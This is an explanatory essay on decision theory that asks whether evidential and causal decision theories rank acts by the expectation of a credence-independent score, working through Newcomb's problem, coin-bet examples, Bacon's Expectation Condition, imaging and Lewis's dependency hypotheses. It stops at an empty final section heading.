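# Can evidential decision theory be written as maximising the expectation of a score?

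## Background: acts, beliefs and two ways to compute expected value

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. The usual rule is to take the act with the greatest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both use this rule, but they compute the average differently, which sometimes changes which act ranks highest.

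In probability theory, an expectation is always the expectation of some quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the number on a die. So we can ask which quantity the agent should average under each theory.

### Worlds, utilities and credences

A possible world is a complete way things might be. As Ahmed explains in *Evidential Decision Theory*, it settles everything, from who won a horse race to whether it rained in Tokyo on a particular day. Nearly all of that detail is irrelevant to most decisions, so one can group worlds that differ only in ways the agent does not care about.

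An agent can bet on a coin that has already been flipped and covered. The agent can either pay $1 for a ticket that returns $6 if the coin landed heads, or reject the offer. There are four relevant worlds: accept and heads, accept and tails, reject and heads, and reject and tails.

The agent's *utility* function u assigns each world w a number, u(w), that measures how good the whole world is for the agent. If the agent cares only about money, and cares about every dollar equally, u(w) can be the agent's net gain in dollars. The four worlds then have utilities 5, −1, 0 and 0.

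A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which it is true. In the example, "the coin landed heads" is a set of two worlds. Acts are also propositions. Accepting the bet is the set of worlds in which the agent accepts, and the agent chooses an act by making that proposition true. This treatment of acts comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who restates it in *Decision*. It allows the agent to have beliefs about what it will do, just as it has beliefs about the weather.

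Those opinions come in degrees. An agent's *credence* in a proposition is how confident the agent is that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A probability function P represents the credences. It gives every world a non-negative number, and these numbers add up to 1. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the numbers for the worlds in it. Credences need not rest on recorded frequencies. In Ahmed's example, a bettor could be 75 per cent confident that the horse Red Cadeaux would win the 2011 Melbourne Cup, even though he had never run that race before and had never met his rival Dunaden.

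*Conditional* probability is credence within a restricted set of worlds. The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

provided that P(A) is not zero. Suppose that the agent with the coin has a credence of one quarter in each of the four worlds. Then the credence in heads given acceptance is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or one half.

One more pair of notions completes the kit. A *random variable* is any function that gives each world a number. (The name misleads a little, since there need be nothing random about it.) Utility is a random variable, and so is the age of the oldest person alive. The *expectation* of a random variable X is its average, with the agent's credences as weights:

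E[X] = Σ P(w) × X(w),

where Σ means "add up over all worlds w". With a quarter on each world, the expectation of utility in the coin bet is (5 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or $1. That figure is no help in deciding what to do. It covers acceptance and refusal together, and what the agent needs is one number for each.

### Two ways to weigh an act

The weights should depend somehow on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts from a student who doesn't study because she reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds numbers to the case. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without, so not studying looks better whether she passes or fails. But she is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and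 only 20 per cent confident if she does not. With those weights, studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

So the weight on an outcome should be its probability *if* the agent does the act, but "if" can mean two things. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates them with the example of someone who does not know how rich she is. If she learns that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex, she should become more confident that she is rich, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes. If she buys a Rolex, she becomes poorer, because they are expensive. Supposing that she owns a Rolex therefore raises the probability that she is rich when she treats it as news, and lowers it when she treats it as something she does.

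EDT goes with the news. It ranks an act A by what will go here under the name of *evidential worth*:

J(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w).

To compute the evidential expected value of A, we multiply the agent's credence in each world, given that A is true, by how good that world is, and add up the results. Worlds in which the agent does not do A add nothing to the sum, because the agent's credence in them given A is zero.

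CDT goes with the doing. There are several versions of it, and the one that matters here is Robert Stalnaker's, which ranks an act by its *causal worth*:

S(A) = Σ P(A > w) × u(w).

"A > w" abbreviates the conditional "if A were true, w would be the way things are". To compute A's expected value this way, we multiply how good each world is by the agent's credence that it would have come about if A were true, and add the results. On Stalnaker's account, "if A were true, B would be" is true just when B holds in the nearest world where A holds, which is roughly the world that departs from the facts no more than A requires.

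In the coin bet, suppose the agent rejects and the coin has landed heads. The nearest world in which the agent accepts is also a heads world, because accepting the bet does not change how the coin landed. So the conditional "if the agent accepted, it would be an accept-heads world" is true in both heads worlds, whether the agent accepts or rejects. Its probability is therefore the probability of heads, one half. The causal worth of accepting is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = $2.

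The evidential worth of accepting is also $2, since the credence in heads given acceptance is one half. Rejecting is worth zero under both formulas. To evaluate accepting, J discards the worlds where the agent rejects and rescales the probabilities of the rest, whereas S uses the probability of the discarded worlds too. The two formulas usually agree in everyday decisions, but they differ when an act is evidence for something it does nothing to cause.

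### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all this.

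Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes that he made both boxes opaque. Later authors pick a percentage so they can calculate. Here it is 99%, meaning that the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, and 0.01 given that the agent takes both.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
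|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With utility equal to dollars, the evidential worths are

J(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000,

J(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a wide margin.

For the causal worths, the agent needs the probability that the opaque box *would* be full if the agent took one box, and the probability that it would be full if the agent took both. These are the same number. The predictor has come and gone, and nothing the agent does now can put money in the box or take it out. Write q for the agent's credence that the box is full. Then

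S(one box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q,

S(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out ahead by $1,000, whatever q is.

The causal worths depend on how confident the agent is that it will take one box. If it thinks it equally likely that it will take one box or both, q = 0.5, and the causal worths are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If it becomes 90 per cent confident of taking one box, q rises to 0.892 and the causal worths rise to $892,000 and $893,000, still $1,000 apart. The evidential worths stay the same, because the agent's credences conditional on each act have not changed.

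The version above makes the predictor 99 per cent reliable given the agent's act. One might also want it to be reliable given the contents of the box, so that among worlds where the box is full the agent takes one box with probability 0.99. Jeffrey points out in *Decision* that conditional probabilities in both directions determine the agent's credence in its own act, which here would have to be exactly one half. He took this as a sign that Newcomb problems specify too much to be proper decision problems. This objection does not apply to the version above, which fixes the probabilities in one direction only.

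Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which choice is right in Newcomb's problem. Those who favour taking both boxes stress that the contents are already settled and that taking both yields $1,000 more in either column. Those who favour taking one box stress that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars. The question about expectations can be answered without settling this dispute, but it does require the two formulas to be different, and Newcomb's problem shows that they are.

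### Where the formulas come from

The formula for J comes from Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He called J the desirability of a proposition and applied it to both acts and non-acts. For example, one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, knowing that one cannot affect the weather. The theory does not use notions of cause and effect. Ahmed, who defends it, summarises its advice as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

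The formula for S comes from a letter that Stalnaker wrote to the philosopher David Lewis on 21 May 1972, just after coming across Nozick's puzzle. In the letter, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980), he proposed that agents compute expected utility with the probabilities of conditionals instead of conditional probabilities. His reason was that deliberation compares what will happen if one does a thing with what would happen if one did something else. In his view, the fact that an act is a sign of some good state is no reason to do it, and "only an ostrich" would think otherwise. Someone who acts for the sake of the sign changes their evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

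Stalnaker also gives a more realistic example, in which a man is deciding whether to smoke. The man considers two explanations of the correlation between smoking and cancer equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or people with a genetic disposition to cancer also tend to inherit the sort of nerves that incline people to smoke. Stalnaker holds that only the first explanation gives the man a reason not to smoke, and the probability of "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" reflects only that causal part of the correlation.

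*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the extreme case, where the man is sure that the gene fully explains the link between smoking and cancer. Smoking is worth 1 to him and cancer is worth −10. His credence in cancer is 0.8 given that he smokes and 0.2 given that he does not. The evidential worth of smoking is then −7 and of abstaining −2, so under EDT he should give up a pleasure that he is certain does him no harm. The causal worth of smoking is exactly 1 higher than that of abstaining. Defenders of EDT reply that the case is badly described, because the man can feel his craving, which is already evidence about the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. If so, his credence in cancer is the same whether or not he smokes, and both theories permit smoking.

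In a 1978 paper, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's proposal and distinguished evidential from causal decision theory. The paper made the proposal public before the letter was published. According to Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, their formula multiplies the desirability of each outcome by the probability that it would obtain if the agent did the act, then adds up the results. This is S with outcomes in place of worlds. They wrote V for the evidential quantity and U for the causal one, and held that U is the genuine expected utility. Lewis also favoured causal decision theory. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, he praised Jeffrey's theory as simple, elegant and powerful but called it "not quite right". Neither his version of CDT nor Brian Skyrms's uses the probabilities of conditionals, partly because it is unclear whether there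 is any fact about how an unflipped coin would have landed if flipped.

### An expectation of what?

Both camps say that a rational agent maximises expected value, but neither formula, as it stands, is an ordinary expectation. The ordinary expectation E[X] weights each world w by P(w), the agent's current credence in it, which is the same whichever act the agent is considering. The weights are P(w | A) in J and P(A > w) in S, and both change with the act A.

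Jeffrey writes J(A) as E(u | A), the expectation of utility under the probabilities that the agent would have after learning A. Likewise, S(A) is the expectation of utility under the probabilities that result from supposing that the agent brings A about. But an agent who is still deliberating has neither learned A nor brought it about, so its credences are still P. If "expected value" means for an act what "expected rainfall" means for a day, the act should have an actual value that the agent is uncertain about, and the average of that value under P should be the number that the agent should maximise according to the theory. The question is whether J(A) and S(A) are each the average under P of such a value.

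## What a score must satisfy

In the coin bet, the actual value of accepting would be $5 if the covered coin shows heads and −$1 if it shows tails. We call this version the *early coin bet* because the coin is flipped before the choice.

### Actual value in the early coin bet

The *actual value* of an act A in a world w, written v_A(w), measures how good A is in w. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, define it as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose the act. They note that it is also called "value", "utility" and "actual utility", and some authors call it "objective value". Here "utility" means only the goodness of a whole world.

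The definition covers acts that the agent does not do. Suppose the agent rejects the ticket, and then someone lifts the cover and the coin shows heads. Accepting would have brought in $5. The refusal did nothing to the coin, so it did nothing to the actual value of accepting either. (This is why people who turn down a bet can sensibly regret it once they see the result.) Accepting therefore scores 5 in both heads worlds and −1 in both tails worlds:

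| World | Utility | Actual value of accepting | Actual value of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, heads | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Accept, tails | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reject, heads | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reject, tails | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a credence of one quarter in each world, the expected actual value of accepting is (5 − 1 + 5 − 1)/4 = $2, and the expected actual value of rejecting is $0. J and S both gave these same values.

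Utility alone could not do this, because it has a single expectation, $1, and one number cannot rank two acts. That expectation also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to accept. If the agent has credence a in accepting, and thinks heads and tails equally likely either way, the expectation of utility is 2a dollars. It falls to zero if the agent is sure of rejecting, although the ticket is still as good a purchase. The expected actual value of accepting is $2 whatever the value of a.

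### The Expectation Condition

A score has to give one number for each pair of an act and a world. Its expectation has to use the agent's present credences, whichever act the agent is considering. The score has to stay the same when the agent's credences change.

The philosopher Andrew Bacon, in a 2022 paper, combined these requirements in his *Expectation Condition*. Let V_P(A) be the number by which a theory ranks act A for an agent with credences P. For EDT this is J(A), and for Stalnaker's CDT it is S(A). The theory meets the condition if, for every utility function u, there is a score v such that, for every act A and every credence function P,

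V_P(A) = Σ P(w) × v_A(w).

The condition ignores cases where V_P(A) has no value, as happens with J(A) when P(A) is zero.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters here. The score comes before the credence function, so one score has to work for all agents who share the same utilities, whatever they believe. If we swapped the order, each credence function could have a score of its own. (Every house has a key that opens it, but it does not follow that one key opens every house.)

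The swapped version is useless because any theory can meet it. For any theory and any credences, let the score of A be V_P(A) in every world. The score is constant, so its expectation is also V_P(A), as required. In the early coin bet, the "actual value" of accepting would then be $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails, even though anyone who buys the ticket either gains $5 or loses $1. Bacon rejects scores that move with belief because they erase the distinction between actual and expected value. The constant score is the plainest example, since it leaves the agent with no uncertainty about the actual value.

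Williams (2022), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, adopts Bacon's notion and compares actual value to truth. He counts a credence as perfectly accurate when it equals the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A desire is perfectly "apt" when its strength equals the actual value of the thing desired. The comparison helps because a credence is already the sort of expectation we are looking for. The agent's credence in heads is the average of the truth value of "the coin landed heads", weighted by the agent's credences, and that truth value does not rise when the agent becomes more confident. As Williams acknowledges, the comparison is imperfect, since a truth value is the same for everyone and an actual value depends on what the person cares about. The Expectation Condition allows for this difference because it lets the score vary with the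 utilities. A score that depends only on the act, the world and the utilities counts as *credence-independent*.

A score must work for every credence function, including those of agents who think that their own choice is evidence about the coin. Checking a single credence function is not enough. With a quarter on each world, for example, the scores in the table have both J and S as their expectation, because the two theories agree there.

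### There is at most one score

For a given theory and given utilities, at most one score can meet the condition. If an agent is certain that w is the actual world, its credence function puts 1 on w and 0 on every other world, so the expectation of any score is the score's value at w. The condition requires this expectation to equal V_P(A), so v_A(w) must be the number that the theory gives to A when the agent is certain of w. The same argument applies to every world, so the whole score is determined.

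An agent who is certain that it rejects the bet and that the coin landed heads is also certain that it would win $5 if it accepted. For this agent, the causal worth of accepting is therefore 5. If CDT has a score, accepting must score 5 in the reject-heads world, as it does in the table.

EDT needs one more step, because J(A) is undefined for an agent who is certain of not doing A. Suppose two scores both meet the condition for EDT. By the argument above, they agree in any world x where the agent does A. Let w be a world where the agent does not do A, and consider an agent whose credence is divided equally between x and w. J(A) is defined for this agent, and both scores have it as their expectation. The scores therefore have the same average over x and w, and since they agree at x, they also agree at w.

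If the agent is certain of a world in which it does A, then J(A) and S(A) both equal the utility of that world. Any score for either theory must therefore equal utility in every world where the agent does the act. Only the scores for worlds where the agent does something else remain to be found, and for each theory at most one assignment of those scores is correct.

### The mixture test

There is also a way to show that a theory has no score without examining candidates. Suppose one agent is 80 per cent confident of heads in the early coin bet and another is 20 per cent confident. The expected actual value of accepting is

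0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = $3.80

for the first agent and

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1) = $0.20

for the second. Now average their credence functions, world by world. The resulting function gives heads a probability of one half, and the expected actual value of accepting under it is $2, which is exactly halfway between $3.80 and $0.20.

This always happens with a fixed score. Let P be a mixture of two credence functions, with weight α on P₁ and 1 − α on P₂, so that P(w) = αP₁(w) + (1 − α)P₂(w) for every world. Then

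Σ P(w) × v_A(w) = α Σ P₁(w) × v_A(w) + (1 − α) Σ P₂(w) × v_A(w).

So if V_P(A) is the expectation of a credence-independent score, its value when P is a mixture of P₁ and P₂ must be the same mixture of V_P₁(A) and V_P₂(A). This is the *mixture test*. A theory that fails it for even one act and one pair of credence functions has no such score.

When there are finitely many worlds and V_P(A) has a value for every credence function, passing the test is also enough. Any credence function is a mixture of functions that are each certain of one world, with the weights P(w). (One can build it by mixing two functions at a time.) A theory that passes the test must therefore satisfy

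V_P(A) = Σ P(w) × (the theory's number for A when the agent is certain of w).

The quantity in brackets does not depend on P. It is the score that the uniqueness argument picked out.

Some familiar operations on probabilities fail the test. Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* gives an example in which two people have different opinions about a basket of fruit. The basket holds either an apple and a banana, or just a pear, or just an apple. One person's credences in these possibilities are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the other's are 1/3 each. Both then learn that there is no banana. If they conditionalise, which means adopting their old credences conditional on the news, their credences in an apple become 1/5 and 1/2, which average to 7/20. But if we average their original credences first and then conditionalise, the credence in an apple is 1/3. The results differ because conditionalising divides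 by the probability of the news, which was 5/6 for the first person and 2/3 for the second.

Leitgeb contrasts this with a case where the two people learn that someone has removed the banana, if there was one. Each should move the probability of "apple and banana" to "just an apple" and leave the rest alone. Their credences in an apple are then 1/3 and 2/3, which average to 1/2, and averaging their credences before revising also gives 1/2. This way of revising probabilities is called *imaging*. It moves each world's probability to a world that does not depend on the person's beliefs. General imaging can spread that probability over several worlds in fixed proportions. Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1982 that, for finitely many worlds, general imaging is the only method of revision that passes the mixture test. J is a sum of utilities weighted by conditional probabilities, so it may fail the test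 too.

### Weaker demands that EDT meets

EDT ranks acts by a number, but that isn't enough to give it the kind of score we need, because a theory can very easily have such a number. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, uses "quantity" broadly, for an assignment of numbers to acts at worlds that may depend on the agent's credences. He observes that if there is always a fact about which acts are rationally permissible, we can assign 1 to every permissible act and 0 to every other act. An agent who maximises this quantity always chooses rationally, but the quantity doesn't explain why those choices are rational.

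EDT also averages utility under a probability function, namely the agent's credences conditional on A. This requirement is stronger but still modest, because each act may have its own probability function. Even maximin, which ranks acts by their worst possible outcomes, meets it. If we put probability 1 on the worst world in which the agent does an act, the average utility is the utility of that world, which nobody would call the act's expected value.

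EDT comes closer to the Expectation Condition than maximin does. Spencer and Wells point out that, if every option has an actual value, one can define both CDT and EDT in terms of it. CDT evaluates an option A by the agent's expectation of A's actual value, and EDT by that expectation *conditional on A*. In Newcomb's problem, the actual value of taking one box is whatever the opaque box holds. The evidential worth of taking one box, $990,000, is the expectation of that amount conditional on taking one box, and the causal worth is the unconditional expectation.

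Defenders of EDT can use the same actual values as defenders of CDT. But with those values, they must change the weights from one act to the next, which the Expectation Condition forbids. They could still meet the condition if some other score had J(A) as its expectation under the agent's present credences.

### The highest score and the highest expectation

Even if a theory has a score, a rational agent need not choose the act with the highest score. Spencer and Wells hold that an agent who knows the actual values of all its options should choose the one with the highest value. But agents rarely know this much, and sometimes the rational choice is an act they know is not the best.

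Spencer illustrates this with a case he calls "Boxes like Miners". An agent must choose one of three opaque boxes. It knows that the middle box contains $9, and that one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other nothing. It thinks the $10 is equally likely to be in the left box or the right.

| | $10 is on the left | $10 is on the right | Expected actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | 10 | 0 | 5 |
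| Take the middle box | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take the right box | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The $10 is in fact on the right, so the right box has the greatest actual value. Spencer says that the agent is *objectively* required to take it, but *rationally* required to take the middle box. The agent can work out that the middle box is not the best one, because wherever the $10 is, the box containing it holds a dollar more than the middle box. Nor should the agent choose the act most likely to be best, since that would rule out the middle box, which has no chance of being best, while the left and right boxes each have a chance of one half.

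The name comes from an older case, which Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, trace to Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all of them, blocking the wrong one drowns all of them, and blocking neither saves 90 for certain. Blocking a shaft at random saves only 50 on average, so the rescuer should block neither, even knowing that a different choice would be better with full information. Muñoz and Spencer report that philosophers now widely accept this conclusion.

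In the early coin bet, if the coin landed tails, accepting scores −1 and rejecting scores 0, but it is still rational to accept. We therefore can't rule out a proposed score just because the rational act sometimes scores lower than an alternative. We should instead check whether the rational act has the highest expected score.

The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the middle box held $4 instead of $9. It would still come second wherever the $10 was, so the order of the boxes in each world would be the same. But its expected actual value would be $4, and the agent should gamble on one of the outer boxes. Williams therefore assumes that actual values work like a temperature scale, on which the zero point and the unit are conventional but comparisons between differences are meaningful.

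## Building the score for causal decision theory

In the early coin bet, accepting scored whatever the agent would have gained by accepting, and the same rule works for any act. Let the *selection function* f take an act A and a world w, and return the world that would have obtained, according to w, if the agent had done A. Bacon defines the actual value of A in w as the utility of that world:

v_A(w) = u(f(A,w)).

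If the agent does A in w, then f(A,w) is w itself, since no world departs less from w than w does. The score is then u(w), as required in worlds where the agent does the act. The definition uses the act, the world and the utilities, but no credences. We still have to check that the expectation of this score is S(A).

### The derivation

Stalnaker's formula, with x for the worlds that might result from doing A, is

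S(A) = Σ_x P(A > x) × u(x).

The conditional "A > x" is true in every world that f sends to x, and in no others. Its probability is therefore the sum of P(w) over the worlds w with f(A,w) = x. Putting this sum in place of P(A > x) gives

S(A) = Σ_x Σ_w P(w) × u(x),

where the inner sum covers only the worlds w that f sends to x. Within that inner sum, x just is f(A,w), so we can write u(f(A,w)) for u(x). And since f sends each world to exactly one place, each world turns up in exactly one of the inner sums. We can therefore drop the grouping and add up the worlds one at a time:

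S(A) = Σ_w P(w) × u(f(A,w)) = Σ_w P(w) × v_A(w).

This is the expectation of the score. The two sides differ only in the order of adding and multiplying. In the early coin bet, Stalnaker's formula adds the probabilities of the two heads worlds to get one half, then multiplies by 5. The expectation of the score multiplies each heads world's probability of one quarter by 5, then adds the results. Both give $2.50 for heads.

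The derivation works for any function that sends each world to a single A-world without regard to credences, whether or not it tracks causes. This matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and the agent has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, observes that many people can hear two conflicting claims as true. One is that if the agent had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the agent would have got $1,000,000. The other is that the predictor would still have predicted two boxes and the agent would have got nothing.

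If f follows the first reading, then in every world taking one box scores $1,000,000 and taking both boxes scores $1,000, so taking one box maximises the expected score. CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever it causally influences. We can construct a score once we have a selection function, but the mathematics does not determine which selection function to use.

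### A coin that nobody flips

The *late coin bet* has the same price and prize as the early one, but someone flips the coin only if the agent accepts. The three relevant worlds are now accept-heads, accept-tails and reject, with utilities 5, −1 and 0. Nobody flips the coin in the reject world, so it isn't obvious what accepting should score there.

The selection function has to return one world. If it returns accept-heads, accepting scores 5 in the reject world, and everyone who turns down the ticket misses out on $5. A fair coin gives no reason to think so. An agent with a credence of one half in rejecting and one quarter in each of the other worlds would then value the ticket at

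0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = $3.50,

and the figure would climb towards $5 as the agent became surer of rejecting. Choosing accept-tails instead makes the ticket look equally bad for no better reason.

Splitting the reject world in two solves this problem. In one of the new worlds, the coin would have landed heads if the agent had accepted, and in the other it would have landed tails. Accepting scores 5 in the first and −1 in the second, and the numbers again match those of the early coin bet.

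Splitting the reject worlds into two kinds is harder to justify in the late coin bet than in the early one. In the early coin bet, the two reject worlds differ in something anyone can see by lifting the cover. In the late coin bet, they agree about every event. In both worlds the agent refuses the ticket and the coin stays in the pocket, and the only difference is what would have happened if the agent had accepted. Assigning every reject world to one kind or the other relies on *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either B would have been true if A had been, or B would have been false. An agent who rejects can never find out which kind of world it is in, because flipping the coin afterwards would be a different flip. It is also unclear what could make one answer right, so the actual value of accepting seems to be indeterminate as well as unknowable.

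A critic can object that nothing else about the world settles these supposed facts. How a coin would have landed ought to depend on something, such as its weight or the force of the flip. But if the flip is really a matter of chance, two worlds can match in all such respects and still differ in how the coin would have landed. The critic can then ask why a decision theory should average over such differences.

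Bacon replies that a concept can be vague and still useful. People use the word "bald" although no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and a score can likewise be useful although it has no definite value in some worlds. The vagueness doesn't trouble Williams either, who attributes to Bacon the view that each world settles all its counterfactuals, but it is indeterminate which world is actual. Williams adds that this view needs further defence, because the agent has to divide their credence between the two reject worlds. Someone must explain why it is reasonable to be half confident of each when there is no determinate fact about which is actual, and the comparison with baldness doesn't explain this.

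Rejecting the principle while keeping Stalnaker's formula creates a worse problem. In an example of Gallow's, someone sells a $1 bet on a coin flip for $100, so the buyer loses $99 on heads and $100 on tails. Suppose that neither "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" nor "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" is true in any world. The agent's credence in each is then zero, so the weights on the outcomes add up to 0 instead of 1, and the formula gives the bet a value of zero. Declining also has a value of zero, so the theory permits buying a bet that is certain to lose at least $99.

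Conditional excluded middle might not be enough to prevent this. Some philosophers count a vague statement as true if it is true on every way of making it precise. On that view, "either you would lose $99 or you would lose $100" can be true even though neither half is true. The formula therefore needs what Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy, which means that in every world there is a particular outcome that the act would have had.

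An act's score might also change if the agent does something else. In *You should believe and desire what would be best*, Roth (2026) considers someone who accepts the late coin bet and loses. With hindsight, it seems that this person should have rejected the bet. But if they had, would it still have been true that accepting would have lost? In the early coin bet it would, because the coin had already landed. In the late coin bet, one might think there is only an even chance of this, in which case rejecting the bet could have changed the actual value of accepting from −1 to 5.

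Roth argues that the value stays at −1. If a bystander could have vetoed the bet, then after the loss it is plainly true that the bystander could have prevented it. This makes sense only if, had the bystander vetoed the bet, it would still have been true that the bet would have lost without the veto. Roth concedes that existing theories of conditionals do not predict this. For the score, it would mean that when f takes an accept-tails world to a world where the agent rejects, it should pick one where the coin would have landed tails. The idea that an offer is worth the same whether or not one takes it up depends on this, but the derivation of S(A) does not, because the score of accepting never requires two such steps in a row.

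### Which theories have a score

One can avoid splitting the reject world by letting statements be partly true. If "the coin would have landed heads" and "the coin would have landed tails" are each half true in the reject world, then accepting scores the average of 5 and −1 there, which is 2. In general, the score of A in w is the average utility of the worlds that might have resulted, each weighted by how true it is that that world would have resulted. Williams shows that the regrouping then works as before, provided that a rational credence in a statement is the expectation of its degree of truth.

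This is a case of general imaging. Half of the reject world's probability goes to accept-heads and half goes to accept-tails, whatever the agent believes. Write t_A(w,x) for the share of w's probability that goes to x when the agent supposes A. The shares from each world add up to 1. The value of the act is then

V_P(A) = Σ_x Σ_w P(w) × t_A(w,x) × u(x),

and by changing the order of the sums we get

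V_P(A) = Σ_w P(w) × [Σ_x t_A(w,x) × u(x)].

The part in square brackets does not depend on P, so it is a credence-independent score. Stalnaker's theory is the special case in which all of a world's probability goes to a single world.

Bacon reports a theorem of Zhang's that also covers the other direction. It applies to all theories that value an act by supposing it, which turns the agent's credences into a new probability function, and then averaging utility under that function. EDT is one of these theories, and its way of supposing is conditionalising. By Zhang's theorem, such a theory has a credence-independent score exactly when its way of supposing is general imaging.

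The reason is that an expectation is linear in P, which is also the property behind the mixture test. Suppose a theory has a score for every utility function and, for simplicity, can value A under any credences. Give one world x utility 1 and every other world utility 0. The average utility under the supposition of A is then the probability that the supposition gives to x. Since the theory has a score for these utilities, that probability equals Σ P(w) t_A(w,x), summed over worlds w, where the numbers t_A(w,x) don't depend on P. Each t_A(w,x) is the probability that x would get if the agent were certain of w before supposing A, so it lies between 0 and 1. Repeating this for every x recovers the whole table of shares, which shows that the theory's way of supposing moves each world's probability in fixed proportions. This is Gärdenfors's result about revising probabilities, applied to decisions.

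Many statements of CDT fit this pattern. According to Gallow, Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce each use a function that takes a world and an act and returns a probability distribution over worlds where the agent does the act. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* likewise uses functions that measure an act's causal powers at each possibility.

But not every form of imaging qualifies. *Causal, Casual and Curious* sets out a form that moves a world's probability to the most similar worlds where the supposition holds, dividing it among equally similar worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities. In the late coin bet, accept-heads and accept-tails are equally similar to the reject world. If the agent's credences are 0.4 in accept-heads, 0.1 in accept-tails and 0.5 in reject, then four fifths of the reject world's probability goes to accept-heads and one fifth to accept-tails. The resulting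 probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the agent's credences conditional on accepting. Because the shares depend on the agent's credences P, a version of CDT that uses this rule has no credence-independent score, by Zhang's theorem.

### Lewis's version

The same thing happens to one of the best-known versions of CDT. To avoid relying on facts about unflipped coins, Lewis built his theory on *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of which of the things that matter to the agent its present act can influence, in what way, and which it can't. Lewis values an act by

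Σ_K P(K) × V(A and K),

where V(A and K) is the average utility weighted by credences conditional on A and K together. The agent first asks how good A would be if K were the right account of what depends on what, and then averages over the accounts.

The early coin bet has two dependency hypotheses. According to one, the coin shows heads, so accepting brings $5 and rejecting brings nothing. According to the other, the coin shows tails, so accepting costs $1. Given either hypothesis and accepting, only one of the four relevant worlds is possible, so the conditional credence in that world is 1. With even credence in heads and tails, the formula gives $2 for accepting, and in general it agrees with Stalnaker's formula.

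Gallow explains that Lewis's dependency hypotheses specify what the objective chances would be for each act. In the late coin bet, none of them specifies how the coin would land. If the agent is certain that the coin is fair, the only hypothesis to consider is that accepting would bring an even chance of heads. This hypothesis has probability 1 and is true in all three worlds. Lewis's formula then reduces to J, the average utility conditional on accepting, so Bacon's proof that no credence-independent score has J as its expectation also applies to Lewis's theory.

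We can check this with the mixture test. Two agents are certain that the coin is fair, but each trusts a fortune-teller who claims to know how it will land.

| | Accept-heads | Accept-tails | Reject | Lewis's value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $3.80 |
| Second agent | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | $0.20 |
| Average of the two | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.70 | $3.20 |

If the value were the expectation of a fixed score, the last figure would be $2. It is higher because the first agent considered accepting much more likely than the second did, so the first agent's credences count for more in the average over the worlds where the agent accepts.

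These agents are peculiar, and a follower of Lewis could object to them. Lewis held that credences should normally match known chances, a rule he called the principal principle. The exception is evidence about the future that bypasses the chances, such as a glimpse into a working crystal ball. Agents who follow the rule and have no such evidence have a credence of one half in heads given that they accept. Lewis's formula then yields $2 for all of them, and a constant score of 2 has the right expectation. The failure appears only when we include agents whose credences depart from the chances. The Expectation Condition includes them because it covers every credence function.

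### Using chances in the score

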